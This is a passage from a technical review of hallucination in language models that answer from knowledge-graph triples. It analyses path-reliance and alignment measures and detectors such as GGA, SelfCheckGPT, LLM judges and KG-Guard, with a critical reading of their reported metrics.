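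Attention was also concentrated on the path in all four groups of the one-hop test. Their average path reliance ranged from 0.701 to 0.754, which corresponds to about 85% to 88% of attention on the path. According to the 2025 paper, the path typically takes up two to four of the 20 triples, so attention spread evenly over triples of equal length would put only 10% to 20% on it. The "low" and "high" groups differ by only about three percentage points, which is a weak basis for describing attention as broad in one and narrow in the other.

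The group with the highest hallucination rate in that test had low path reliance, and the overall pattern doesn't fit the theory either. If the groups are about equal in size, 13.6% of the answers with low path reliance were hallucinated, compared with 10.2% of those with high path reliance. Average path reliance can still be higher for hallucinated answers if a few of them have very high scores. But the table gives no reason to expect fewer errors from a model that relies less on the path.

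Canedo tested more directly whether models go wrong because they neglect the surrounding facts, by varying the number of triples in the prompt. If they do, removing those facts should make the answers worse. On 77 questions, F1 was 0.752 with only the path in the prompt, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50, differences well within chance. Replacing all the surrounding triples with facts from an unrelated question changed F1 by only 0.003. The results show that strong models can answer as well from the path alone. They do not prove that smaller models behave the same way, because Canedo used much stronger models than Llama-2-7B and did not measure their attention.

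The number of path triples may also distort the measure. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 20 triples of equal length, a question with two path triples has a PRD of −0.8, and one with ten has a PRD of 0. The model reads both prompts in the same way, but the second question appears to involve more path reliance because it has more answers. Questions with long answer lists may also be harder, in which case high path reliance would correlate with hallucination even if attention played no part in causing it. Comparing questions with the same number of path triples would remove this problem.

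Li and colleagues' argument is stronger for longer questions, where a shortest path can differ from the correct one. One three-hop question asks, "What types are the films starred by actors in Jack Reacher?" If *Jack Reacher* is an action film and "Action" is a gold answer, the shortest path is a single triple that gives the film's own genre. A model that relied on that triple would be taking a real shortcut, because it would reach the right word by answering a different question. Two-hop questions have a similar problem when films share a genre as well as a director, because the program includes every shortest path. The measure then mixes the correct evidence with irrelevant links, and a high score does not show which the model used.

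Hallucinated answers had higher average path reliance and lower average alignment in every dataset and model that Li and colleagues report, which would be unlikely if the measures were pure noise. The measures could be useful for detecting hallucinations even if they do not identify the cause. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational and say that interventions could clarify what happens. The tests show that alignment is associated with errors, but not that low alignment causes them or that a model would improve if it paid less attention to the path.

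### When memory overrides the prompt

Much of the argument about feed-forward layers comes from studies of text retrieval. Sun and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers, summaries and other texts in which people marked the hallucinations. They trace hallucinations to lost output from copying heads and too much memorized knowledge from late feed-forward layers.

Each attention head gets a score for its use of the passages. The score compares the vector of the token being written with the average vector of the 10% of passage tokens that the head attends to most. It was higher for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. Unlike path reliance, the score depends on whether the output resembles what the head attended to, so a head can attend strongly to the right sentence and still get a low score.

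When a model hallucinates, it often seems to have attended to the relevant text. The researchers took hallucinated responses and found the part of the source text that received the most attention while the model was writing the error. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this part contained the information needed to expose the mistake. The same could happen with triples, which would explain how a model can put 85% of its attention on the path and still answer wrongly.

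Sun and colleagues measure the contribution of memory by converting the model's running vector into next-token probabilities just before and just after each feed-forward layer. The more the two sets of probabilities differ, the higher the layer's score. Late layers scored higher in hallucinated responses. However, the score measures how much a layer changes the prediction without identifying the source of the change, so a layer that raises the probability of a correctly copied name from low to high would also score highly.

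They then replaced the attention patterns of 32 copying heads with random ones and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes made truthful responses less likely and had a larger effect than the same changes to nearby heads or layers. This shows that these heads and layers affect whether the model produces truthful text. It is weaker evidence about ordinary hallucinations, because random attention and a tenfold increase push the model far outside its normal state.

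Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, tried the opposite intervention, reducing the layers' activity. They first asked Llama-3-8B each question several times without any passage and kept its most frequent answer. Two other models then judged whether this answer conflicted with an accurate passage. In conflicting cases, a group of middle and late feed-forward layers was unusually active. Reducing their activity made answers that conflicted with the passage less likely.

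This is the most direct causal evidence for the memory account, since the answers came from memory by design. But the main comparison is with the unaltered model, and weakening several layers could make many kinds of text less likely, including correct answers. Showing that these layers favour memory in particular would require repeating the measurement on answers supported by the passage with these layers weakened, and on the conflicting answers with other layers weakened.

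A narrower intervention changes one internal feature at a time. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's vector into many separate features. Strengthening one feature in Llama-3.1-8B just before a hallucination led the model to leave out an invented detail, such as a specific age or time. This worked only for features that became active before the error, because those that became active during or after it were too late to prevent it.

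Changing the prompt can also test for a cause, although it does not locate the fault inside the model. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) added one correct intermediate answer to the prompts for 160 three-hop questions. When the prompts included retrieved passages, the rate of confident hallucination rose from 0.613 to 0.656. Without passages, the rate fell from 0.594 to 0.534, but this drop was not statistically significant. The paper proposes that a true first step and plausible surrounding text make the model more likely to fill in the remaining steps from memory. A subgraph that contains the first triple of a chain but not the rest could have the same effect, though the experiment did not use graphs.

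Canedo's results with graph triples give some idea of how much models rely on memory. Models were given a subgraph from an unrelated question and allowed to use their own knowledge. Average F1 was 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on those they could not. Since the subgraph was unrelated, all the correct answers must have come from memory or chance. When the prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts, F1 fell to 0.005, mostly because they declined to answer. Recent models can evidently avoid answering from memory when told to, at least if the prompt contains nothing relevant. The experiment does not cover the harder case, in which the prompt contains relevant triples that disagree with memory.

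When Markowitz and colleagues replaced the names of countries with invented ones, overall scores changed by only 0.2%, so memory was not a major cause of the errors in their tests. But a model could hardly have memorised the answers, because the questions were about small samples of a graph, for example how many of a country's links appeared in the prompt. Memory could interfere much more with answers to MetaQA's questions, which are about well-known films.

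None of the interventions inside the model used graph triples. A test with triples would be fairly simple on MetaQA, because the gold path is known for every question. Researchers could weaken the late feed-forward layers on the same 5,000 questions and see whether the model gives fewer wrong names from memory without losing correct answers. They could also block attention to the triples outside the gold path, which should produce more hallucinations if neglecting those triples causes them.

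## Detecting hallucinations from the model's internal signals

A hallucination detector scores how likely each answer is to be wrong, so that a system can check or withhold the riskiest ones. Some detectors use signals from inside the model, such as its attention, its internal vectors or the probability it gave each token. The model computes most of these anyway, so collecting them takes little extra computation, but only for someone who runs the model.

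The main example for knowledge graphs is Graph Grounding and Alignment (GGA), which Li and colleagues built on the two measures described in the previous section. On MetaQA's one-hop questions, GGA reached an AUC of 0.834 for one model and 0.853 for another. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher score than a random correct one, so guessing would give 0.5. The two internal measures alone reached 0.657 and 0.673. In their published form, they also require the gold answer.

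### How GGA works

GGA checks a language model's ordinary output. The model receives 20 triples and a question, and lists its answers, each after the marker "ans:". The detector then computes path reliance from the model's attention to the gold path, and semantic alignment from how closely the model's internal vectors match the triples on and around that path.

Next, GGA collects surface cues from the reply's text: its length, repetition, average word length, share of unique words, number of commas, number of question marks, and whether it contains "ans:".

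Finally, a program called XGBoost turns all these features into a probability of hallucination. It builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. One tree might check whether alignment is below 0.35 and, if so, whether the reply has more than three commas. Trees can therefore detect combinations of features that a single cut-off would miss.

Li and colleagues used 37,500 questions from the one-hop training set, 30,000 to build the trees and 7,500 to check them. They collected answers from Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and labelled each by comparing it with the gold answers. GGA leaves the language model unchanged, but the detector needs thousands of labelled examples.

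### Results on one-hop questions

Li and colleagues compared GGA with six simpler detectors. Three of them measure the model's confidence. Suppose that a model writes "Ana Brandt" in two tokens, giving "Ana" a probability of 0.40 and "Brandt" a probability of 0.98:

```
perplexity                = 1 / √(0.40 × 0.98) = 1.60
token confidence          = (0.40 + 0.98) / 2  = 0.69
highest token probability = 0.98
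```

High perplexity or low confidence should indicate a possible hallucination. The other three detectors compare texts. BERTScore matches individual words using their vectors, embedding divergence compares a single vector for each text, and the contradiction detector uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another.

| Detector | AUC, Llama-2 | Precision | Recall | AUC, Qwen2.5 | Precision | Recall |
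|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGA | 0.834 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.853 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Perplexity | 0.458 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.494 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Token confidence | 0.502 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.497 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Highest token probability | 0.500 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.442 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| BERTScore | 0.637 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.487 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Embedding divergence | 0.691 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.490 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
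| Contradiction | 0.574 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.504 | 0.06 | 0.74 |

Precision here is the share of flagged answers that were hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flagged. To turn them into counts, one also needs the overall hallucination rate. Li and colleagues do not state it for the test set, but GGA's precision, recall and F1 scores together imply about 7.2% for Llama-2 and 6.3% for Qwen2.5. For every 1,000 answers, that gives roughly:

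| | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 72 | 63 |
| Hallucinated and flagged | 37 | 35 |
| Hallucinated but missed | 35 | 28 |
| Correct but flagged | 29 | 53 |

Withholding every flagged answer would cut the hallucination rate among the remaining answers to 3.7% for Llama-2 and 3.1% for Qwen2.5. It would also remove 29 correct answers per 1,000 for Llama-2 and 53 for Qwen2.5. That could be worthwhile where errors do serious harm, but the detector still misses nearly half of them.

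### Why the simpler detectors did so badly

The comparison exaggerates GGA's lead because Li and colleagues used weak versions of the simpler detectors. They capped token confidence and the highest token probability at 0.95. In the example, "Brandt" has a probability of 0.98 because the surname is almost certain once the model has written "Ana", whether or not Ana Brandt is the right answer. If most replies contain at least one token with a probability above the cap, most will get the same score. This probably explains the AUC of exactly 0.500 for Llama-2.

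A better confidence measure uses only the token the model was least sure of, which in the example is "Ana". In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared this with averaging confidence over all tokens, using two models and four sets of general-knowledge questions. Using the least confident token gave a higher AUC in seven of the eight comparisons, with scores from 0.54 to 0.87. The questions came without a graph, so the gain may not appear on MetaQA.

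The three text comparisons also used little relevant information. The main text of the GGA paper describes comparing the reply with the gold answer, but according to the appendix, the code compared it with the question. "Ana Brandt" neither resembles nor contradicts "Who directed *The Salt Road*?", so a low score gives almost no indication of whether she directed it. In addition, each simple detector had one feature and a basic classifier, while GGA had several features and boosted trees.

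The detectors also seem to have been tested on different samples. For Qwen2.5, the figures for five of the six simple detectors fit a sample of exactly 500 answers, 31 of them hallucinated. With so few hallucinations, each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.1. For Llama-2, the figures for three of the simple detectors fit a sample of 1,500 answers with a hallucination rate of 12.9%, well above the 7.2% implied for GGA. The higher rate would favour the simple detectors on precision. On such a sample, GGA's precision would rise from 0.56 to about 0.71 if its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

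### What the surface cues contribute

Li and colleagues also trained detectors on parts of the feature set:

| Features | AUC, Llama-2-7B | AUC, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Path reliance | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| Semantic alignment | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| Both internal measures | 0.657 | 0.673 |
| Both measures and surface cues | 0.833 | 0.851 |

The internal measures raise the AUC by 0.157 and 0.173 over guessing, and the surface cues add a further 0.175 and 0.178. On Llama-2, the two internal measures do worse than embedding divergence, which reached an AUC of 0.691 on its own sample without access to the model's internals. The paper has no result for the surface cues alone. If they reached an AUC of 0.8 by themselves, the internal measures would add very little.

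The 2026 ACL paper does not mention surface cues and reports AUCs of 0.833 and 0.851 for the two internal measures alone. The December 2025 paper reports the same AUCs and recall for the full feature set, which includes surface cues. The results for each measure separately are also the same in both versions. The ACL paper's headline scores therefore almost certainly come from the detector with surface cues, and the earlier ablation does not support its claim that the internal measures are enough.

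The cues may work because they predict how the scoring rule will treat a reply. A reply without "ans:" may fail because the scorer cannot extract an answer from it. A reply with a question mark may have repeated the question. The number of commas roughly tracks the number of names in a list, and a long list has more chances to differ from the gold list. Exact match and token F1, the two scoring rules that Li and colleagues describe, are also sensitive to the length of a reply. A detector can learn these patterns without learning whether the graph supports the answer.

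*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of problem in detectors for general question answering. Many papers label an answer as hallucinated if its score on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the gold answer, is below 0.3. This rule closely resembles Li and colleagues' threshold for token F1. Three people checked 200 answers, a sample weighted towards cases where ROUGE-L disagreed with a language model acting as judge. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels and 74% of the judge's. The gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample.

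How well the detectors appeared to work depended on which labels were used. With Mistral-7B on a set of search questions, perplexity had an AUC of 0.852 under ROUGE-L but 0.584 under the judge. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop because they divide by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score, as is usual, gives 31%. The effect also varied by model. For Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity's average AUC rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725.

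The average length of ten sampled answers, used as a detector, reached an AUC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral under the judge's labels. Semantic entropy, a more elaborate method that measures how much the meanings of sampled answers differ, reached 0.773 and 0.732. Incorrect answers tended to be longer, so length provides some real information about correctness. But repeating the same sentences four times also raised the measured AUC on the search questions from 0.852 to 0.964 under ROUGE-L, although this added no new claims.

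GGA's surface cues could benefit from either effect. A simple check would be to train one detector on the cues alone and another on the internal measures, then test both against labels for each returned entity. If the cues lost most of their advantage, that would mean they had been predicting the scoring rule's output.

### Whether GGA could run on new questions

The December paper presents GGA as a detector that needs no labelled answers. However, both internal measures and the choice of the 20 triples in the prompt start from the path to the gold answers, which are not available in actual use.

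This also makes the test easier than real use. Suppose the question is "Who directed *The Salt Road*?" and the model answers "Leo Marsh", who acted in it. The path is the triple naming the director, Ana Brandt, so the detector measures whether the model attended to the correct evidence. Both measures therefore contain information about the right answer. The number of path triples also indicates roughly how many gold answers there are, which affects how easily a reply passes the scoring rule.

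An obvious substitute is the path to the answer the model returned. For a correct and complete reply, this is the same path as before. For "Leo Marsh", however, it is the triple that lists him as an actor. If the model copied his name from that triple, it probably attended closely to the triple and has vectors that match it, so the wrong answer could look well aligned with the graph. A name that is not in the graph would have no path, but a simple lookup catches those errors without any internal signal.

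Alignment is easier to adapt than path reliance because it already uses neighbouring facts as well as the path. A working system could compare the model's vectors with every retrieved triple, which needs no gold answer. Li and colleagues did not test this version, and it could still give a high score to a wrong name copied from a nearby triple.

### Longer questions and tables

The ACL paper says that its findings enable detection on multi-hop questions and tables, but the detector scores it reports are all for one-hop questions. For the other settings, Li and colleagues compare averages and hallucination rates between groups of answers:

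| | Path reliance, correct | Path reliance, hallucinated | Alignment, correct | Alignment, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA, two hops | 0.701 | 0.793 | 0.395 | 0.342 |
| Tables | 0.493 | 0.563 | 0.537 | 0.486 |

All four differences are statistically significant and in the expected direction. For the table questions, the test statistics and the hallucination rate of roughly 85% imply that either measure alone would have an AUC of about 0.57. Combining the measures might help, as it did on one-hop questions, but these averages cannot show by how much, or whether a detector trained on one-hop questions would work on longer ones.

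### What other studies find in the model's internal states

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that learns from labelled examples to recognise hallucinations in the model's internal vectors. It uses much more of the model's internal activity than GGA, which compresses that activity into two numbers. A probe needs no gold path, so it could run on new questions.

The most favourable evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, who studied 12 models on four sets of general-knowledge questions. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, an ordinary probe had AUCs from 0.70 to 0.89. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave AUCs of only 0.45 to 0.58.

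Luo and colleagues tested what the probes were using by blocking attention to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". For some answers the probe's prediction changed, so it must have depended on how the question and answer fitted together. For others it stayed the same even when the researchers removed the question entirely, so it was apparently based on the answer alone. The cases that depended on the question more often involved well-known entities and had higher accuracy.

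Luo and colleagues used this distinction to build better detectors. One predicts the kind of case and adjusts the attention between answer and question accordingly. It makes this adjustment only while checking the answer, so the answer does not change. Its AUCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.94, and it beat the ordinary probe in all eight comparisons. Internal vectors can therefore contain much more information about errors than GGA's two measures capture.

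Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the model's internal signals mostly show whether it is recalling something it learned, and much less whether the answer is true. For example, a model asked where Barack Obama was born may say "Chicago", a city it strongly associates with him. This error comes from recall, as a correct answer does. A model that knows nothing about a person may guess a city, which produces different internal signals.

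To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers turned 12,293 Wikidata triples into sentences for a model to complete, without giving it the graph. They then blocked attention to the subject's name. If the model's predictions changed more than they did for the average correct answer, they counted the error as associated with the subject. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

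| Signal, Llama-3-8B | AUC, associated errors | AUC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's vector | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's vector | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Part of the gap comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated if it relied strongly on the subject, so a probe based on attention to the subject was bound to detect these errors poorly. The sorting did not directly use the last token's vector or the token probability, so it affects those results less, and both show the same pattern.

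The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. About 84% of the errors in Cheang and colleagues' data were unassociated, so a probe could have a high overall AUC while missing many of the associated errors. Luo and colleagues did not report results for the two kinds of error separately. In Cheang and colleagues' data, associated errors were more common for popular subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 1% of answers about the least-viewed.

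The harder kind may be more relevant to knowledge graphs, because almost every name in a retrieved subgraph has some connection to the topic entity. For example, a model that answers "Tom Reyes" when asked who acted in *Night Ferry* has picked a name with a strong link to the film. If copying a related name from the prompt resembles recalling one from memory, a probe will have difficulty distinguishing this error from a correct answer. Cheang and colleagues did not test that case.

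*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) made a broader comparison, testing 22 detection methods on six datasets with text passages instead of triples. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained the text of both the right and the wrong answer. A program that only compared wording reached an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four. The researchers' own probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. GGA's use of the gold path is a milder case of the same problem, since it also gives the detector information that would be missing in practice.

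On HaluBench, a mixed set of questions, the best probes scored 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the wording program. Results were much worse on RAGTruth, the dataset that Sun and colleagues used, where most methods were close to guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there, but their results table lists one method at 0.39 and another, which measures how much the model's vectors vary across ten sampled answers, at 0.78.

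That result is weaker than it looks because the RAGTruth sample had only 500 answers, 400 for training and 100 for testing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's main probe used 49,164 features, which is a lot to learn from 400 examples, and with 100 test answers each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.12. They also did not test any method that tries to measure copying from the prompt, such as path reliance or Sun and colleagues' score for copying heads.

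## Detecting hallucinations from the question, graph and answer alone

Many language models are available only through a service that returns text, so users cannot inspect attention or internal vectors. A detector for such a model has only the question, the retrieved subgraph and the answer. It can repeat the question and compare the model's replies, use a second model to judge the answer, or run a classifier trained on the graph.

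Sawczyn and colleagues compared all three on knowledge graphs. Their graph classifier, KG-Guard, did far better than the alternatives on WebQSP but led by much less, or not at all, on CWQ and PUGG. When the answers came from a different question-answering system, a language model judge had the best F1 on all three datasets.

### Asking again and comparing

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) assume that a model will repeat facts it has learned but change invented details from one reply to the next. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, then labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand and found errors in about 73% of them. For each passage, they generated 20 more with GPT-3 at a higher randomness setting and asked ChatGPT whether each new passage supported each original sentence. A sentence's hallucination score is the share of new passages that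 do not support it.

This method reached an area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) of 93.4. AUC-PR is roughly a detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score 73.0, the percentage of items that were hallucinated. The best detector based on GPT-3's token probabilities scored 87.5.

Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The overall score barely changed, at 93.6, but the score rose from 53.2 to 65.3 on the harder task of finding entirely false sentences in passages that were not false throughout. Checking against evidence can therefore work better than checking against samples, and a system that answers from a graph already has the evidence.

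Sawczyn and colleagues adapted the method to graphs. They put the same question and subgraph to the model five or ten times, and scored each returned entity by the share of new replies that omit it. Suppose that a model answers "Who acted in *Night Ferry*?" with Iris Cole, Paul Wren and Tom Reyes, and that five new replies are:

```
1. Iris Cole, Paul Wren
2. Iris Cole, Tom Reyes
3. Iris Cole
4. Iris Cole, Paul Wren, Tom Reyes
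5. Iris Cole, Paul Wren

Iris Cole: 0/5 = 0.0    Paul Wren: 2/5 = 0.4    Tom Reyes: 3/5 = 0.6
```

A cut-off of 0.5 would flag Tom Reyes, who wrote the film. But Sok, Luz and Haddam (2025) point out in *MetaRAG* that the method fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. If the model consistently misread `written_by`, Tom Reyes would score 0.

Long answer lists cause the opposite error. WebQSP has about ten gold answers per question, and the model typically returned three names. If it returns a different three in each sample, correct names get high scores. This may be why ten samples gave an AUC-PR of only 52.8 on WebQSP, where guessing gives 49.1, but did much better on PUGG, which has fewer than two gold answers per question.

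### Asking a second model to judge

A judge is a language model that receives the question, the triples and the proposed answers, and decides which answers are hallucinated. Sawczyn and colleagues tried two judges, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-5-mini. Some prompts also included the triples the answering model cited and its summary of its reasoning.

Both judges missed many errors. GPT-5-mini, given all the extra material, had a precision of 85.3% on WebQSP but a recall of 45.3%, so most answers it flagged were hallucinated, but it missed more than half of the hallucinated answers. Llama-4-Scout's recall was at most 27.6%. It was judging its own answers, and a model that has misread the triples may well misread them again. The extra material did not reliably help, and on PUGG it lowered Llama-4-Scout's F1 from 68.8 to 60.8.

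Some of these misses may come from WebQSP's gold answer lists, which are incomplete. If a judge correctly accepts an answer that the lists omit, the scoring counts a missed hallucination. A classifier trained on the same labels has an advantage over the judge, which isn't trained on them, because it can learn what the lists tend to omit.

### How KG-Guard works

The graph around an answer can show that the answer is wrong. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives the example of a question asking for the Marvel Cinematic Universe film in which Chadwick Boseman plays the title character. A language model answered *Daredevil* instead of *Black Panther*, and the subgraph connecting the entities indirectly shows the error.

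KG-Guard learns to recognise such patterns with a graph neural network, which computes a vector for each node from its own features and its neighbours'. For example, the question might be "Who acted in *Night Ferry*?" and the answers Iris Cole and Tom Reyes.

KG-Guard first turns text into vectors. A ready-made sentence encoder, which stays fixed during training, converts the question, every node's name and every relation's name into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Each node v then gets the features

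```
x_v = [ name vector | topic mark | answer mark | question flag ]
```

The topic mark is one of two learned vectors of 20 numbers, depending on whether the question names the node. The answer mark works the same way, but depends on whether the model returned the node. *Night Ferry* gets the positive topic mark, and Iris Cole and Tom Reyes get the positive answer mark.

Next, KG-Guard adds a node for the question. This node's name vector is the question's vector, and its flag is 1 instead of 0. Edges in both directions connect it to the topic entities, so the question can influence the vectors of nearby nodes.

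The network updates every node by message passing. Zhu and colleagues give the update rule for GINE, the simplest to write down of the three network types that Sawczyn and colleagues tested in full:

```
new h_v = MLP( h_v + Σ_u ReLU( h_u + e_uv ) )
```

Here h_v is the node's current vector, the sum runs over its neighbours u, and e_uv is the vector of the relation between u and v. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and MLP is a small neural network. The node for Iris Cole receives a message that combines *Night Ferry* with `starred_actors`, and the node for Tom Reyes receives one that combines the same film with `written_by`. KG-Guard's main version, a GraphTransformer, also learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Both versions update the nodes twice, so information can travel two hops.

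Finally, another small network takes each answer node's vector h_a together with the question vector z_q and produces a probability of hallucination:

```
p(hallucinated) = σ( MLP([ h_a | z_q ]) )
```

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each returned name gets its own score, so a system can reject Tom Reyes and keep Iris Cole.

KG-Guard has 358 million parameters, including those of its fixed encoder, and training adjusts only 2.5 million of them. Sawczyn and colleagues describe it as about 305 times smaller than competing language models, a ratio based on Llama-4-Scout's 109 billion parameters. Llama-4-Scout uses only 17 billion of those at a time, about 47 times KG-Guard's total. KG-Guard checks an answer without calling a language model, while a judge needs one call and the larger version of SelfCheckGPT needs ten.

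### The labelled answers

Sawczyn and colleagues collected real errors for training by running the question-answering system KAPING on WebQSP, CWQ and PUGG. KAPING puts retrieved triples in the prompt of a language model, here Llama-4-Scout. Each name the model returned became one example, labelled by whether it was on the gold answer list. All names from one question stayed in the same split, so no detector saw a test question during training.

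| Test set | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, including abstentions | 4,842 | 5,840 | 1,884 |
| Hallucinated | 46.2% | 55.1% | 62.9% |
| Correct | 47.9% | 21.7% | 24.9% |
| Abstentions | 5.8% | 23.1% | 12.2% |
| Hallucinated, leaving out abstentions | 49.1% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
| Questions with a gold answer in the subgraph | 63.0% | 39.9% | 47.7% |

KG-Guard ignores abstentions because "unknown" is not a node, so it cannot tell a justified abstention from one where the graph had the answer.

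Many of the errors come from retrieval. When no gold answer is in the subgraph, every name the model returns counts as hallucinated. The model abstained on 39% to 55% of these questions, depending on the dataset. The published rates imply that about 27% of the WebQSP questions it answered had no gold answer in the subgraph, compared with about 43% for CWQ and 40% for PUGG. When a gold answer was present, 39% to 42% of the returned names were still hallucinated.

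A detector can therefore succeed either by detecting that retrieval has failed and rejecting every answer, or by separating right names from wrong ones in a good subgraph. Sawczyn and colleagues do not report detection scores for the two cases separately, so it is unclear how much of KG-Guard's performance comes from each.

### Why F1 flatters the detectors

The main comparison uses F1 for the hallucinated class. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a text model, on the same labels as KG-Guard, with the subgraph written out as a list of triples.

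| Detector, F1 | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| RoBERTa | 63.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 10 samples | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 5 samples | 58.9 | 82.3 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5-mini judge, graph and reasoning | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5-mini judge, graph only | 55.9 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout judge, graph only | 36.7 | 60.2 | 68.8 |
| Always "hallucinated" | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
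| Random | 49.6 | 58.3 | 58.8 |

A program that calls every answer hallucinated does surprisingly well. If a share p of the answers is hallucinated, its precision is p and its recall is 1, so

```
F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

CWQ:    2 × 0.717 / 1.717 = 0.835
WebQSP: 2 × 0.491 / 1.491 = 0.659
```

This program is useless because it rejects every correct answer, yet KG-Guard scores only 3.9 points higher on CWQ and 0.8 points higher on PUGG. Its 16.1-point lead on WebQSP, where the classes are nearly balanced, is much stronger evidence that it can detect hallucinations.

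F1 also doesn't show what share of correct answers a detector wrongly flags. KG-Guard's precision, recall and accuracy imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 12% of the correct answers on WebQSP, a third on CWQ and 60% on PUGG. On PUGG, the GPT-5-mini judge given only the graph wrongly flagged about 7%, although its F1 was lower than KG-Guard's. A system that withheld every flagged answer would lose far fewer correct answers using the judge than using KG-Guard, but would let more errors through. Raising KG-Guard's cut-off would also reduce its false alarms.

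AUC-PR gives a fairer picture because it covers every possible cut-off, and the trivial program scores no better than guessing:

| Detector, AUC-PR | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 91.4 | 94.2 | 90.0 |
| RoBERTa | 70.2 | 95.5 | 86.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 10 samples | 52.8 | 79.8 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5-mini judge, graph and reasoning | 65.5 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5-mini judge, graph only | 64.2 | 85.8 | 89.5 |
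| Llama-4-Scout judge, graph only | 53.5 | 80.7 | 83.5 |
| Always "hallucinated" | 49.1 | 71.7 | 71.6 |

On this measure, KG-Guard scores well above guessing on all three datasets. RoBERTa scores slightly higher than KG-Guard on CWQ, the dataset with the most training examples, but does badly on WebQSP. Its accuracy there had a standard deviation of 20.5 points across three training runs, so at least one run probably failed. With a different retrieval method, the three runs gave similar results but RoBERTa's F1 was still only 65.7, so instability does not fully explain its poor performance.

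AUC-PR is unfair to the judges, however. They answer yes or no, so they have only one cut-off, and the calculation treats all the answers that they accept as equally risky. GPT-5-mini's score on WebQSP follows directly from its precision, its recall and the share of hallucinated answers:

```
0.853 × 0.453 + 0.491 × (1 − 0.453) = 0.655
```

A judge that gave a probability for each answer might score higher. Comparing precision at the judge's recall is more informative. KG-Guard is probably more precise on WebQSP, since its precision averaged over all levels of recall is above the judge's 85.3%. On PUGG, the judge with only the graph had a precision of 96.3% at a recall of 72.3%. KG-Guard is unlikely to match that, given its overall score of 90.0.

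### What the classifier relies on

Sawczyn and colleagues removed parts of KG-Guard to see which ones mattered. Removing the graph network lowered F1 by 11.4 points on WebQSP, 4.6 on CWQ and 2.0 on PUGG. This left F1 at 83.0 on CWQ and 81.7 on PUGG, both below the scores of the program that labels every answer "hallucinated". Removing the marks and the question node together lowered F1 by an average of 2.2 points.

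They also tried two simpler networks, GCN and GraphSAGE, that ignore the names of relations. The input to these networks shows that Iris Cole and Tom Reyes are both connected to *Night Ferry*, but not that one acted in it and the other wrote it. GraphSAGE reached 79.2, 86.5 and 83.6 on the three datasets, within three points of the full KG-Guard each time. This suggests that much of KG-Guard's success comes from using an answer's position in the graph, but the networks differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of relation names. It also remains unclear how well KG-Guard detects answers reached by the wrong relation.

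### Other models and pipelines

When Gemma 4 E4B and GPT OSS 20B generated the answers instead of Llama-4-Scout, KG-Guard had the highest F1 in five of six tests and was half a point behind SelfCheckGPT in the sixth. It also did well with subgraphs made of the 100 triples most similar to the question.

The result changed with G-Retriever, a system that uses a language model trained on each dataset's questions. GPT-5-mini, as judge, had a higher F1 than the main version of KG-Guard on all three datasets: 85.9 versus 77.4 on WebQSP, 88.4 versus 86.4 on CWQ, and 90.5 versus 86.9 on PUGG.

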